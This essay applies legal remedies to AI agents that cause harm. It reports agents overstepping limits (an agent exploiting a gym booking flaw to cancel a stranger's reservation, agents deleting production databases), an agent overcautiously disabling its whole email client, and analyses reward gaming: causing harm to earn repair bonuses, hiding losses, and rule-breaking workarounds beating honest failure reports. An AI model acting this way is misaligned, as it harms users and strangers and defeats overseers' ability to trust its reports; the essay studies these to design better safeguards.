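In law, a claim is based on the claimant's loss rather than on what the claimant demands. The International Law Commission's final commentary on state responsibility, available from Legal Tools, uses that loss as the reference point for valuing property. It cites the case of the *Saiga*, a ship from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that Guinea had wrongfully detained. An international tribunal awarded just over $2.1 million for losses such as repairs and the detention of the crew. It rejected a claim for lost ship-registration revenue because Saint Vincent had produced no evidence of that loss.

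An earlier version of the commentary, in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), acknowledges a worry that full reparation could be crippling for the state that owes it. The Commission responded by giving each form of reparation its own limit. A state need not make restitution if the burden would be disproportionate. Compensation covers only the damage the wrongful act caused, excluding damage that is too remote. Satisfaction, which includes apologies, must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliating to the state that gives it.

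The limit on satisfaction responds to past abuses. The Commission cites the demands that foreign powers made of China in 1900, after the Boxer uprising, and those made of Greece in 1923, after the killing of the Italian general Enrico Tellini. Demands for apologies are especially easy to escalate because an insult, unlike a missing $600, is hard to measure. A user who received the wrong plane ticket could reasonably expect the operator to admit the error and explain how it will prevent another, but could not reasonably insist that its chief executive apologise on television.

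The party at fault doesn't get to decide what it owes either. In the *LaGrand* case, the United States apologised to Germany for failing to tell two German nationals about their right to contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice held that an apology was not enough where people had faced long detention or severe penalties. An agent should therefore be as suspicious of its operator's first offer as it is of a user's first demand.

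A demand is still useful as evidence. Suppose the user in the ticket example asks for $5,000. The agent shouldn't agree just because she is angry, but it should ask what the figure covers. If she explains that the client was also going to discuss a project worth $2,000 in profit, and her records suggest that she wins half of such projects, her loss is larger than the agent thought:

600 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $1,600

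The operator might argue that it could not have foreseen the extra $1,000. If the user can't point to further losses, repeating the demand more forcefully should not increase the amount. Asking the same question about the published names would have justified deleting them from memory, which could prevent a repeat, but not leaving the server.

Loyalty to the user does not require an agent to exaggerate on her behalf. *Yelen v. Banks*, a 1958 decision available on Justia, involved an agent who did. Yelen contracted to handle a claim for Banks, prepared an inflated statement of the loss, rejected an offer of $700 and then did nothing more. The court found that Banks was right to end the contract. It held that an agent must use reasonable care, try to achieve the principal's purpose and disclose all relevant information. An AI agent that demanded $5,000 and lost its user a prompt $600 would fail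 her in much the same way.

### A user who thinks the limit is wrong

The operator pays the bill, so its estimate could easily be too low. The user should be able to correct the facts and add losses the operator missed. While they argue, the operator can pay whatever it doesn't dispute, such as the $450 if it disputes only the $150 profit.

If the user is still dissatisfied, someone other than the agent needs to decide. A human employee can correct a misunderstanding but still works for the operator. A court or tribunal is independent, and going to one can be worthwhile. Moffatt won far more than the voucher he had turned down, though he risked losing C$125 in fees.

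Few people would risk C$125 and wait months over a disputed $150, so an operator that underestimates small losses will rarely have to defend its figures in court. The operator could pay for a quick review by an outside body and agree in advance to accept the result, but the user would need to remain free to reject it and sue. The agent should tell her about this review when it gives her the estimate, because she is unlikely to look for it after being told she can have only $450.

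## When repairing the user's loss would harm someone else

In the ticket example, only the user and the operator have much at stake in the repair. But agents also work in systems that their users share with strangers. In 2026, an agent in Australia removed a stranger from a waitlist while trying to help its user.

### The waitlist incident

The user was Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, who had been experimenting with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. According to Fox News, Bird wanted a place in a popular Pilates class. The agent found that it could reserve classes weeks beyond the gym's booking window because the booking software did not enforce the limit. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the software let one member cancel another's reservation,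 and tested this on the person in first place. The cancellation went through, and Bird moved up to third.

He asked the agent to undo it. The agent replied, "bad news — I can't add them back", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026).

Accounts differ on several details. Engadget reports that the bookings ran months ahead, while PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* says they ran several weeks ahead. PBS also dates the incident to August, when the story broke, but others place it in April. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the stranger lost a place in the class rather than on the waitlist.

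Fox News reports that Bird asked whether moving up was possible, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him. This difference matters most for repair because if he only asked a question, the agent could have completed its task by answering no.

The story rests on Bird's account and the agent's messages. The booking software's developer declined to discuss specific security issues, and Anthropic did not respond to reporters. The security expert Schneier (2026) repeated the story as a warning in *AI Genie in the Wild*. Some readers doubted the story, one of them because it came from someone with a financial interest in AI. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), took the report seriously enough to issue advice the day after it appeared, but added no evidence of its own.

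### What repair means for each person

Bird has no reported loss to compensate. Restoration would return him to fourth place, while fulfilment would put him first, which would require three other people to leave the list.

Restoration would put the removed member back at the front of the queue, and compensation would pay for the lost chance of a class. Fulfilment doesn't apply in the same way, because the agent had promised this person nothing. But the counterfactual baseline can lead to a similar result. If a place in the class opened, the removed member would have attended had the agent not interfered, so they have lost a class as well as their position in the queue.

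Suppose we call the removed member A and the next two people B and C. If nobody else leaves the list and A does not rejoin, the results are:

| Places that open | Who would have attended | Who attends after the removal | Who gains a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| One | A | B | B |
| Two | A and B | B and C | C |
| Three | A, B and C | B, C and Bird | Bird |

A loses a class if any place opens, but Bird gains one only if exactly three open. A gain-based remedy against Bird would therefore usually give A nothing. Moving Bird back to fourth wouldn't help A either, unless someone also put A back on the list.

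The agent could not do that, but the gym's staff probably could. Bird had the agent draft an email to the software provider about the security flaw, and the agent returned the draft to him for approval. That email might protect other members in future, but a message to the gym about this cancellation would have helped A more, as long as it arrived before a place opened.

The agent should not try to rebuild the queue through the same flaw, for example by cancelling B, C and Bird so everyone could rejoin in the right order. That would interfere with two more strangers, and the agent already knew it could not add people back.

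Wang and colleagues observe that the person an agent harms often has no way to contact the agent. A might have noticed only that a reservation had disappeared, so the gym would have to explain what happened and ask what A wanted.

If the class has already taken place, the remaining options are money or another class. Suppose a class costs $30 and there was a 60% chance that at least one place would open. The lost chance was worth 0.6 × $30 = $18, so one free class would be worth more than the user lost. Putting the user first on next week's waitlist would push everyone already on that list down by one, though it might seem a closer substitute for what was lost. An extra place in a class that isn't full would not disadvantage any other member.

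Bird seems to have set up the agent himself, which would make him its operator as well as its user, so he is the obvious person to pay for the harm. Axios notes that responsibility for an agent's harm can be split among several parties, including the user and the company that made the model. The gym could reasonably contribute too, because its software let any member cancel anyone's reservation.

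### Protection for people who acted in good faith

Putting A back would move B and C down one place each. This seems fair if nothing else has happened, since they moved up by accident and gave nothing in return. It seems less fair if B has been offered a place in the class and has hired a babysitter. In private law, courts often have to decide when the interests of an innocent third party should prevent them from restoring the original position.

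In *Lewis v Averay* (1971), a man posing as a well-known actor bought a car with a worthless cheque, then sold it to someone who bought it in good faith. The English Court of Appeal let the new buyer keep the car. The original owner could have cancelled the first sale because of the fraud, but had not done so before the second one. Someone who buys from an outright thief must usually return the goods, even if they suspected nothing.

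If an agent wrongly cancels a user's airline seat and the airline sells it to another traveller, the user can't expect the airline to remove that traveller. The operator has to find her another seat or pay her. The user's position is less clear if an agent sells her bicycle without permission. She never agreed to the sale, but she connected the agent to her marketplace account, which made its offer look like hers. The buyer would probably keep the bicycle, though the operator could offer to buy it back.

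The House of Lords considered similar questions about money in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), in which a solicitor, Cass, had stolen from his firm. One of the judges imagined Cass spending £20,000 of the firm's money on a car. The dealer would owe the firm nothing, because he had given a car worth £20,000 in exchange. If Cass had instead given the £20,000 to a friend, she would normally have to return it. But if she had innocently spent it on a car she would not otherwise have bought, she would owe only the car's second-hand value. If that was £14,000, the firm could seek the other £6,000 only from Cass.

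The friend's defence is called *change of position*. *Taking Stock of the Change of Position Defence* gives the example of a shopper who is mistakenly paid an extra $100. She spends it on lunch at a hotel instead of her usual $5 chicken rice, so she has a defence for $95. A $100 fine for jaywalking would not count, because the mistake did not cause it. She also could not use the defence if she had known about the overpayment when she spent the money.

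Suppose an agent mistakenly pays $800 to a user's former tutor. The tutor thinks the money is a late bonus and spends $500 of it on a trip he would not otherwise have made. The user can recover $300 from him, and the operator should pay her the other $500. Persuading the bank to reverse the whole payment would be a perfect compensating action in software terms, but it would leave the tutor paying for the trip. The agent should tell him about the mistake quickly, because he has no defence for money he spends once he knows.

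People can change their position without spending anything. In the High Court of Australia's *Australian Financial Services and Leasing Pty Limited v Hills Industries Limited* (2014), a fraudster tricked a finance company into paying two equipment suppliers. The payments were meant to clear existing debts to the suppliers. The court unanimously let the suppliers keep the money. As the University of Melbourne explains, repaying it would have left them as unpaid creditors of a company in liquidation. By similar reasoning, B would have a good case for keeping a place in the Pilates class after turning down a place elsewhere to accept it.

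A court may refuse to enforce a promise when keeping it would violate someone else's rights. In *Warmington v Miller* (1973), a tenant agreed to sublet a workshop although the lease did not allow it. The English Court of Appeal refused to order the tenant to grant the sublease because that would have breached the landlord's rights. The would-be subtenant could still claim damages.

Suppose a user asks an agent to enter her sales figures in a shared team budget, but it enters last year's figures and three colleagues then build their plans on them. Replacing the budget with the version she intended would fulfil her request but delete her colleagues' work. As with a user's own later edits, the agent should change only what it got wrong, but here it should also tell the colleagues which of their calculations may have changed.

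In all these cases, protecting the third party rules out one form of repair but doesn't cancel the user's claim against the operator. If the traveller keeps the seat, the operator still owes the user another seat or its value.

### An outcome the user was never entitled to

Fulfilment fails for a different reason when nobody could properly have given the user what she wanted. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), Patel gave Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's share price using inside information. The information never arrived and Mirza placed no bets, but he didn't return the money. The UK Supreme Court held that Patel could recover the money even though he had paid it for an illegal purpose, but he had no claim to the profit he had hoped to make.

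Bird's request was much more innocent, but the same distinction applies. If the agent had acted properly, it would have told him that it could not move him up the list, and he would have stayed fourth. The correct-conduct baseline therefore gives the same result as restoration, and no one owes him the value of being first.

The gym could also cancel Bird's bookings beyond the permitted window without owing him those classes. But suppose the agent had given up an ordinary Tuesday booking to make one of those bookings. Bird held that place under the gym's rules, so he could reasonably ask for it back if it was still free. If another member had taken it, that member should keep it.

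The difference can also affect a payment. Suppose an agent buys a user a plane ticket for $250 by claiming a student discount, without telling her. She is not a student, and an ordinary ticket costs $450. The airline discovers this, cancels the ticket and refunds the $250, but the fare has now risen to $500. If the agent had booked honestly, she would have paid $450, so the operator owes her:

500 − 450 = $50

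Paying her $250 would preserve the price she thought she had found, but $200 of that would replace a discount she was never entitled to.

Moffatt also received roughly the fare that a chatbot had described, although Air Canada's policy did not allow it. But Air Canada was responsible for the misleading answer and could have honoured the fare at its own expense. Bird's agent could move him to the top only by putting him ahead of people who were not responsible for what he had been told.

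The agent could still look for another way to achieve Bird's original aim, such as a similar class with places left. Gardner's theory supports this, because Bird's reason for the request remains even if he cannot have what he asked for.

### Should an agent favour its user?

Agency law requires an agent to be loyal to the person it represents, which might imply that an AI agent repairing a mistake should put its user first, even when a stranger has lost more.

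The best argument for this is that people need someone to take their side. A lawyer who gave the other party's interests equal weight would not be much use to a client. An agent also knows far more about its user's needs than about a stranger's, and the stranger may have an agent too. If only one 8 am seat remains in the ticket example, few people would expect the agent to leave it for another traveller who might need it more.

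The best argument against favouring the user is that nobody can authorise an agent to take what belongs to someone else. Bird had no right to cancel A's reservation, so he could not have given the agent permission to do it. A has a claim because A lost the reservation, regardless of any relationship with the agent. Bird also chose to use the agent and hoped to benefit from it, while A did neither. If agents always repaired their users' losses first, strangers would suffer more of the harm from mistakes they had no chance to prevent. A stranger's own agent would be little help if neither it nor the stranger learned what had happened.

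Both arguments can be right if they apply to different activities. A courier works for the sender and should deliver the sender's parcels before doing favours for anyone else. But if the courier's van hits two parked cars, the firm owes both owners compensation on the same basis, even if one of them is the sender. An agent can likewise be loyal to its user while carrying out a task and impartial among the people it has harmed when repairing the damage.

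Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive accidentally deletes the user's holiday videos and a neighbour's tax records, which the neighbour needs tomorrow. It has time to recover only one folder before new data overwrites the other. The agent should recover the tax records, even though loyalty to the user would favour the videos, because the tax records matter more and the same mistake caused both losses. If the losses were equal, it would be reasonable to recover the user's folder.

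Impartiality does not require the agent to weigh everyone's interests in every repair. It can buy the last 8 am seat for its user because other travellers, though they might like that seat, have no right to it. But A had a right to keep the reservation. The agent should therefore respect strangers' rights when it repairs its user's loss, and treat strangers and its user equally when it repairs losses that it caused to both.

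A's claim has limits too. Like the complainant in *Agents of Chaos*, A is not the agent's owner. A could ask for the place back or a free class, but could not insist that Bird shut the agent down.

Loyalty and impartiality are hardest to separate in decisions about disclosure. A could not get the place back unless someone told the gym, but telling the gym might have led it to ban Bird. The agent was right to let Bird approve the email about the flaw, since the email concerned his conduct as well as the software. If he had refused to let anyone tell the gym about A, the agent should at least have explained that his silence would leave A without the place, and refused to help him hide what had happened. It is less clear whether the agent should also have contacted the gym against his wishes. A lost Pilates class seems too small a harm to justify that, but a stranger's cancelled operation would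 seem serious enough.

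## Writing repair into an agent's objective

A designer who trains an agent to repair its mistakes has to decide on a remedy before the harm happens, whereas a court decides afterwards. The remedy can therefore affect what the agent does before it harms anyone. An agent's *objective* is whatever its training and instructions push it to achieve, and designers often express it as a score. If harm lowers the score by a fixed amount, the agent may cause harm whenever doing so gains it more than that. If repair raises the score, the agent may learn to create problems to repair. Either can happen without the agent intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

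### Permission or payment

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, asked how the law should protect something once it has decided who is entitled to it. They distinguished three kinds of rule:

- Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the thing must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without consent, but must pay a value that a court or other public body sets.
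- Under a rule of *inalienability*, the holder can't sell it, even to a willing buyer.

The same thing, such as a house, can have all three kinds of protection. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but the government can take the house and pay compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

The choice between a property rule and a liability rule can decide whether the user keeps her old bicycle. Its market price was $200, but she would not have sold it for less than $350. Suppose a buyer values it at $250 and offers that much. Under a property rule, the agent asks her, she refuses, and she keeps the bicycle. Under a liability rule with compensation set at $200, the agent can sell it without asking her, pay her $200 and record a $50 gain. But the sale has destroyed $100 of value, because the bicycle has gone from someone who valued it at $350 to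 someone who values it at $250. Calabresi and Melamed similarly argue that a thief who is willing to pay an object's assessed value has not shown that it is worth more to him than to its owner.

Calabresi and Melamed defend liability rules where bargaining is too difficult. In their example, a town wants a park on land divided among 1,000 owners. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total. The park is worth creating, but if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, nobody will build it. Accidents raise a similar problem because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone the car might hit.

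A thief, by contrast, knows what he wants and who owns it, so he could have offered to buy it. Calabresi and Melamed would therefore charge him more than the object's value even if the police caught every thief. They call the extra amount an "undefinable kicker", meant to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

An agent is like the thief when it knowingly sells, deletes or cancels something of the user's, because it could usually ask her first. That is a strong reason to require her permission. When it misreads a date, it is more like the driver. It doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so payment afterwards may be her only protection.

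Some claims should also be inalienable. The EU's new product liability directive bars contract terms that exclude a manufacturer's liability, so a user can't give up her claim for deleted photographs in return for a cheaper subscription.

### Efficient breach

Some economists apply the logic of a liability rule to promises. According to *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (2007), the classic economic justification for expectation damages is the theory of *efficient breach*. Under this theory, the law should permit and encourage people to break a contract when breaking it produces a greater net gain than keeping it.

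Suppose an operator agrees to scan a user's family photographs on Friday for $300, payable afterwards. The scans are worth $400 to her. Another customer then offers $700 for the same Friday. If the operator takes the second job and pays the user the $100 she would have gained, it keeps

700 − 100 = $600

instead of $300. She has her $100, the new customer has the scans, and nobody is worse off. If the new customer had offered less than $400, the operator would have made more by keeping its promise. Expectation damages therefore lead it to break the contract only when someone else values the slot more than she does.

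The calculation works only if $100 is the right figure. If the user's father is dying and wants to see the pictures, the scans might be worth $900 to her, although a court would probably not count most of that. The operator would still take the $700 job, giving the slot to the person who valued it less.

The best-known criticism of efficient breach is moral. Many people think that someone who makes a promise gives up the right to break it, and that paying damages doesn't restore that right. The legal scholar Klass considers a defence that if both parties to a contract expect breach with payment, neither has grounds to complain of it. The defence compares efficient breach with a film about marital infidelity, in which the characters all know that their circle tolerates affairs within certain rules, so they do not wrong one another by having them.

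That may describe two trading companies, but it is harder to apply to someone who tells an assistant to book a flight and expects it to do so. The operator would have to explain in advance that the assistant might take a better offer, and the user might then choose a different assistant.

The operator could also ask the user to release it from the contract. It would gain $400 by switching customers, before paying her anything, and she would lose only $100, so they could bargain for a price in between, as in Nozick's market compensation. Allowing the operator to break the contract without her permission mainly lets it keep the whole surplus.

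### From legal rules to code

*Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) examines what happens to such rules when a machine has to follow them. A designer can forbid a self-driving car to enter a junction on a red light, or can assign a numerical penalty to running the light, which the car weighs against the benefit of arriving sooner. The ban works like a court's injunction and the penalty like a liability rule, though an infinite penalty is equivalent to a ban.

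People treat a red light as something between an absolute rule and a cost. Most drivers stop even when nobody is watching, but would drive through to escape an oncoming truck. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about its material consequences. Lemley and Casey think few people are like this, but a machine that treats the law only as a cost is like this by design.

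Several remedies work partly through human psychology. Taking away everything a wrongdoer gained may deter people more effectively than a larger award of damages, but a profit-maximising program would count the loss only as an amount of money. Lemley and Casey quote the scholar Peter Asaro, who observes that we punish a person who misbehaves but fix a machine. Asaro adds that the difference is smaller than it looks, because punishment is a clumsy way of changing a person's aims.

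The operator also pays a $600 judgment, and the agent changes only if the operator retrains it or gives it new instructions. Lemley and Casey list reasons the operator might not do so: the company may expect someone else to pay, its engineers may resent the legal department's involvement, and some of the harms may have been unpredicted. They suggest relying less on fault and more on rules that make companies pay for the harm their machines cause. They also raise the possibility of comparing each machine with others of its type and perhaps shutting down the worst 10% every year.

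Accurate prices can get a company into trouble too. Juries have punished companies for writing down how much they thought a life was worth, even though a machine can't weigh a risk to life without such a figure. Lemley and Casey see this as a reason to limit juries' control over remedies. But the jurors may have a point when it comes to agents, because an operator whose files contain the line "family photographs: $5,000" has decided to treat the photographs as something it can destroy and pay for, even if it valued them carefully.

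Part of Lemley and Casey's 2019 analysis is now outdated. They wrote that machines lack common sense and need every exception spelled out, so a car told not to cross a double yellow line would also need instructions about children, dogs and squirrels. Riedl and Desai point out that training has made language models better at inferring what a user left unsaid. But somebody still has to define the score used in training, and an agent can understand an instruction and still break it, as Replit's agent did when it deleted Lemkin's database.

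Riedl and Desai give another reason why legal penalties translate badly to AI agents. A human agent with authority to spend $100 on overnight delivery who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50, and knowing this encourages care. Software has nothing to pay with, so Riedl and Desai reject the idea of designing AI agents to respond to incentives and penalties as people do. They would rely partly on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. If a hosting company's API requires a second confirmation from the owner before deleting a database, the agent's command alone cannot delete it, whatever the agent's objective rewards.

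### What a price for harm does

Suppose a user holds a $450 non-refundable ticket, and the overbooked airline offers $500 to anyone who gives up their ticket. The agent could surrender her ticket without asking and give the $500 to the operator. If the agent's designer subtracts $450 from its score for losing the ticket, its score still rises by $50.

The charge also has to allow for harm that nobody detects. If the operator discovers 60% of such losses, the expected charge is only

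0.6 × 450 = $270

so any shortcut worth more than that pays. Lemley and Casey describe the standard economic solution, which is to raise the penalty until the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty equals the harm. Here the charge would have to be

450 / 0.6 = $750

This matches the user's loss but doesn't protect her ticket, because the shortcut is worth more than the loss.

| Charge when detected | Expected charge | What a $500 shortcut earns |
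|---|---|---|
| $450 | $270 | $230 |
| $750 | $450 | $50 |
| $900 | $540 | minus $40 |

The charge has to exceed $500 / 0.6, or about $833, to stop the agent. Like a gain-based remedy, that figure depends on what the agent gains. The $750 charge sets a price on taking the ticket, while a charge above $833 comes closer to a property rule. Even the higher charge would fail if the airline raised its offer enough.

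Imposing large penalties on a few human offenders seems unfair because those who get caught pay for the rest. Lemley and Casey note that this objection largely disappears with machines. The more serious problem is that nobody knows the detection rate. If the operator actually finds 30% of losses, the $750 charge has an expected value of only $225. Incident records can't establish the rate because they contain only the harms that someone noticed.

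Charging for detected harm also discourages disclosure. Reporting the lost ticket raises the chance of detection from 60% to 100% and the agent's expected charge by $180. A designer could charge $450 for a loss the agent reports and $1,000 for one that somebody else discovers. Hiding the loss would then cost an average of $600, which is more than the charge for reporting it. But an agent that takes the $500 and promptly reports what it did would still come out $50 ahead, so the lower charge for reporting would not prevent the harm.

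### Paid to cause and repair

Lemley and Casey open their article with a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. It improved for a while, then began turning away near the edge and flying out. Whenever it had left the circle in earlier tests, the engineers had switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone had learned that the best way to get closer to the centre was to leave the circle and have the engineers repair the error.

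A reward for repair can have this effect directly. Suppose an agent loses 80 points for harming a user and earns 100 for putting the harm right. Each time it does both, it gains

−80 + 100 = 20

An agent that hides and then finds the same folder fifty times would earn 1,000 points. The user would be back where she started, apart from the disruption and the risk that one of the fifty repairs fails. Like the offsetting agents in the side-effects research, which undid their own good work, this agent exploits a score that rewards movement in one direction more than it penalizes movement in the other.

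The simplest safeguard is to make the bonus smaller than the penalty. A more complete condition includes the cost of carrying out the repair and anything the agent gains from the harm itself:

gain from the harm + bonus − cost of repair − penalty < 0

Suppose the penalty for causing harm is 80 points, the bonus for repairing it is 60, and the repair takes 10 points' worth of the agent's time and effort. Once harm has happened, repairing it gains the agent 50 points, so it has a reason to do it. Causing harm in order to repair it loses 30 points overall.

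Now suppose the harm comes from a shortcut worth 50 points. Without a bonus, the shortcut would lose 30 points. With the bonus, it earns

50 + 60 − 10 − 80 = 20

The bonus has cancelled the deterrent. The designer would have to set the bonus above 10 points to encourage repair and below 40 to deter the shortcut. If a shortcut were worth 80 points or more, no bonus could do both.

If some harm goes undetected, the original cycle can earn points again. If the agent is penalized only 60% of the time but always collects the bonus, the expected penalty falls to 48 and the cycle earns 60 − 10 − 48 = 2 points. An agent could avoid the penalty by deleting a folder, reporting it missing, and letting everyone assume that someone else had deleted it. The agent should therefore get no bonus until someone has checked what caused the damage.

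Another approach is to score the situation rather than the repair. If an intact folder is worth 0 and a missing one is worth −80, deleting the folder loses 80 points and recovering it regains them. Machine learning researchers call this *potential-based reward shaping*. Any sequence that ends where it began adds up to zero, or to less than zero once the effort of repair is counted. The method depends on how well the score describes the situation. If the score covers only files, a user who spent a night believing her photographs were gone counts as unharmed once they are recovered. The designer can account for this by adding a small penalty that repair does not reverse.

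Designers can also train repair separately. The test tasks in BackBench and *SecondChance* begin after the harm, so an agent can't gain anything in them by causing it. But these tasks don't teach an agent to avoid harm, and an agent trained on both kinds of task could still combine what it learned. If an agent has picked up a harmful habit, Lemley and Casey suggest modifying an earlier version of the code that worked, which may be better than patching the current one.

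### One score for harm and repair

The simplest design combines the original task, any harm and any repair in a single score. The agent uses this score both to decide whether to risk the harm and to rank ways of recovering from it, whereas Li and colleagues' formula is used only for the ranking.

In the ticket example, the outcome depends on whose money the score counts. A designer who doesn't want the agent to waste anyone's money might add the user's and the operator's together.

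| Option | User | Operator | Plain total | Total if the user's dollars count 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay her the $600 | +$600 | −$600 | 0 | +300 |
| Buy the 8 am seat | +$600 | −$700 | −100 | +200 |

Under the plain total, the agent has no reason to compensate her, because compensation only moves money from one person to another. Counting her dollars 1.5 times gives it a reason to pay. But if seeing the client in person is worth another $100 to her, the seat scores 1.5 × 700 − 700 = 350 and becomes the better option. The agent would then be relying on a figure she never gave it. A score that counted only her money would lead the agent to overpay, because paying her $5,000 would always score higher than paying her $600.

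With the PocketOS database, the danger comes earlier. Suppose deleting a storage volume without checking saves $50 of work, and losing the company's production data would cost $1 million. The deletion is worthwhile on this score if the chance that the volume holds production data is below

50 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 20,000

An agent that believes it is in a test environment might well estimate a lower chance than that, and nobody could show beforehand that the estimate was wrong.

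A critic can say that this design lets the agent gamble with other people's property at prices they never accepted. Lemley and Casey reply that machines in the real world have to weigh risks, and that one with too many absolute prohibitions can hardly do anything. Every booking puts some of the user's money at risk, and she accepts that risk when she asks for the booking, but PocketOS had not accepted any risk to its customers' records. The reply therefore justifies scoring decisions within the task the user assigned, but not decisions about things she never put at the agent's disposal.

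### A ban and a separate recovery procedure

The second design forbids certain harms outright and uses a separate procedure to handle any that occur. The separate procedure is necessary because, if breaking the ban carries an infinite penalty, the agent's score is minus infinity whether or not it then recovers the data. The main objective therefore gives the agent no reason to try.

Li and colleagues use a similar division. They assume that the main program has detected the harm, and their design then gives control to a dedicated recovery routine that does not pursue the original task. This also removes the reward for causing damage and then fixing it, provided that points from recovery never count towards the main objective. If designers train one model on the combined total, that reward returns.

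The database case suits this design well because the rule "Do not delete production data without the owner's confirmation" is clear and the hosting company can enforce it. If the deletion happens anyway, the recovery procedure can cancel the agent's access and contact the host.

The wrong-ticket case is less suited to a rule. "Cause no loss" is too vague to follow, and a ban on spending would prevent the agent from booking anything. A ban on non-refundable purchases without approval is more useful, because the approval screen would have shown the user the word "Saturday". If she approved the purchase without reading, the recovery procedure would take over. It might stop once she had her $450 back, without booking the 8 am flight, because that flight was part of the task the agent had dropped. Designers can reduce this problem by giving the recovery procedure her original request as evidence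 of what she still wants.

Bans can also do damage in unforeseen cases. Lemley and Casey imagine a court ordering self-driving cars never to hit pedestrians. The cars might avoid ordinary streets and crowd onto the motorways. They also discuss algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Men reoffend more often than women, so an algorithm barred from considering gender will treat women as more dangerous than they are. Similarly, a ban on deletion would prevent an agent from erasing old bank statements when the user asked it to.

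Consent answers much of this objection. If the ban is a property rule, the user can lift it for a particular act, so the designer doesn't need to list every acceptable deletion in advance. Consent doesn't help when something urgent comes up while she is asleep, unless she has left instructions. Operators can also use Lemley and Casey's advice to courts, which is to allow time to test a new restriction before it takes effect, because code written in a hurry may cause more problems than it solves.

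### An ordered list

A third design gives the agent a sequence to follow after a mistake.

| Step | The wrong ticket | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Buy nothing more with her card | Stop writing to the storage and give up the access token |
| Disclose | Tell her and the operator about the Saturday seat and the current prices | Tell the founder and the host what was deleted and when |
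| Preserve options | Put a free hold on the 8 am seat | Ask the host to keep every copy, and save the logs |
| Let the user choose | Offer the flight, the money, a video call or the Saturday trip | Ask whether to run on the three-month-old copy or wait for a newer one |
| Repair | The operator buys the seat or pays her | Restore the data and add any bookings made since |
| Resume the task | Only if she still wants to travel | Only with access that can't reach production data |

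The agent doesn't have to assign a value to the meeting or the database, because the user chooses before the agent repairs anything. The agent must first report the mistake, even before it knows whether it can fix it. Repair plans helped in *SecondChance*, which gives some support to explicit instructions of this kind, but the agent must also be able to carry them out.

A strict order of priorities can produce absurd results. If stopping the harm always comes first, an agent could spend the evening closing off tiny risks while somebody else buys the last 8 am seat. The agent that disabled its entire email client to protect one secret made roughly this mistake. Disclosure can also cause delay if the agent writes a full account before placing a two-minute hold.

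Designers can meet this objection by defining when each step is good enough, and by letting the agent take steps together when they don't conflict. The agent could place the hold and send a one-line warning at almost the same time, then send the details later. This brings back some of the weighing that the list was supposed to avoid, but only over a few minutes' delay, which matters much less than sacrificing the user's ticket.

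The list doesn't remove the danger of rewarding repair either. If a trainer awards 20 points for each of the six steps, an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it perfectly earns 120 points, more than the 80-point penalty for the mistake. A mistake followed by a perfect repair has to score lower than no mistake at all.

The three designs work better together than separately. The agent should be banned from acts that it knows would destroy or give away something of the user's, unless she lifts the ban. After a mistake, it should follow the list. Once the user has said which outcomes she would accept, a score is useful within the list for comparing repairs, such as two data-recovery firms with different fees and success rates.

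### When failing is the right result

An agent under pressure to finish a task has a reason to take shortcuts, so how its developer treats failure matters as much as how it treats harm. Microsoft addressed this in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for its own models released in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is intended to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) notes that the code bans certain actions outright. Microsoft has asked for feedback on the draft.

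THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

That rule would have prevented the harm in the Pilates case, but it protects a user less well if the agent fails halfway through. In the ticket example, the agent took the $400 refund before it bought the new seat. If it had stopped there because it lacked permission to buy one, she would have had no ticket. It should have secured the new seat before giving up the old one, so that a failure would leave her with a flight.

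Training also has to make honest failure worth choosing. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for apparent success and nothing for reporting that it failed. Breaking a rule to finish costs 80 points, but only 60% of violations come to light. When the agent can't finish honestly, the workaround earns

100 − 0.6 × 80 = 52

so it beats an honest report. If the designer gives 60 points for reporting a failure, the report wins. But this also weakens the incentive to try. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success used to add 50 points to the agent's expected score. Now it adds only 20, because the agent can collect 60 points without making the attempt. The designer can avoid some of this loss by giving the credit only when the agent's records show a genuine attempt, or a rule that prevented one.
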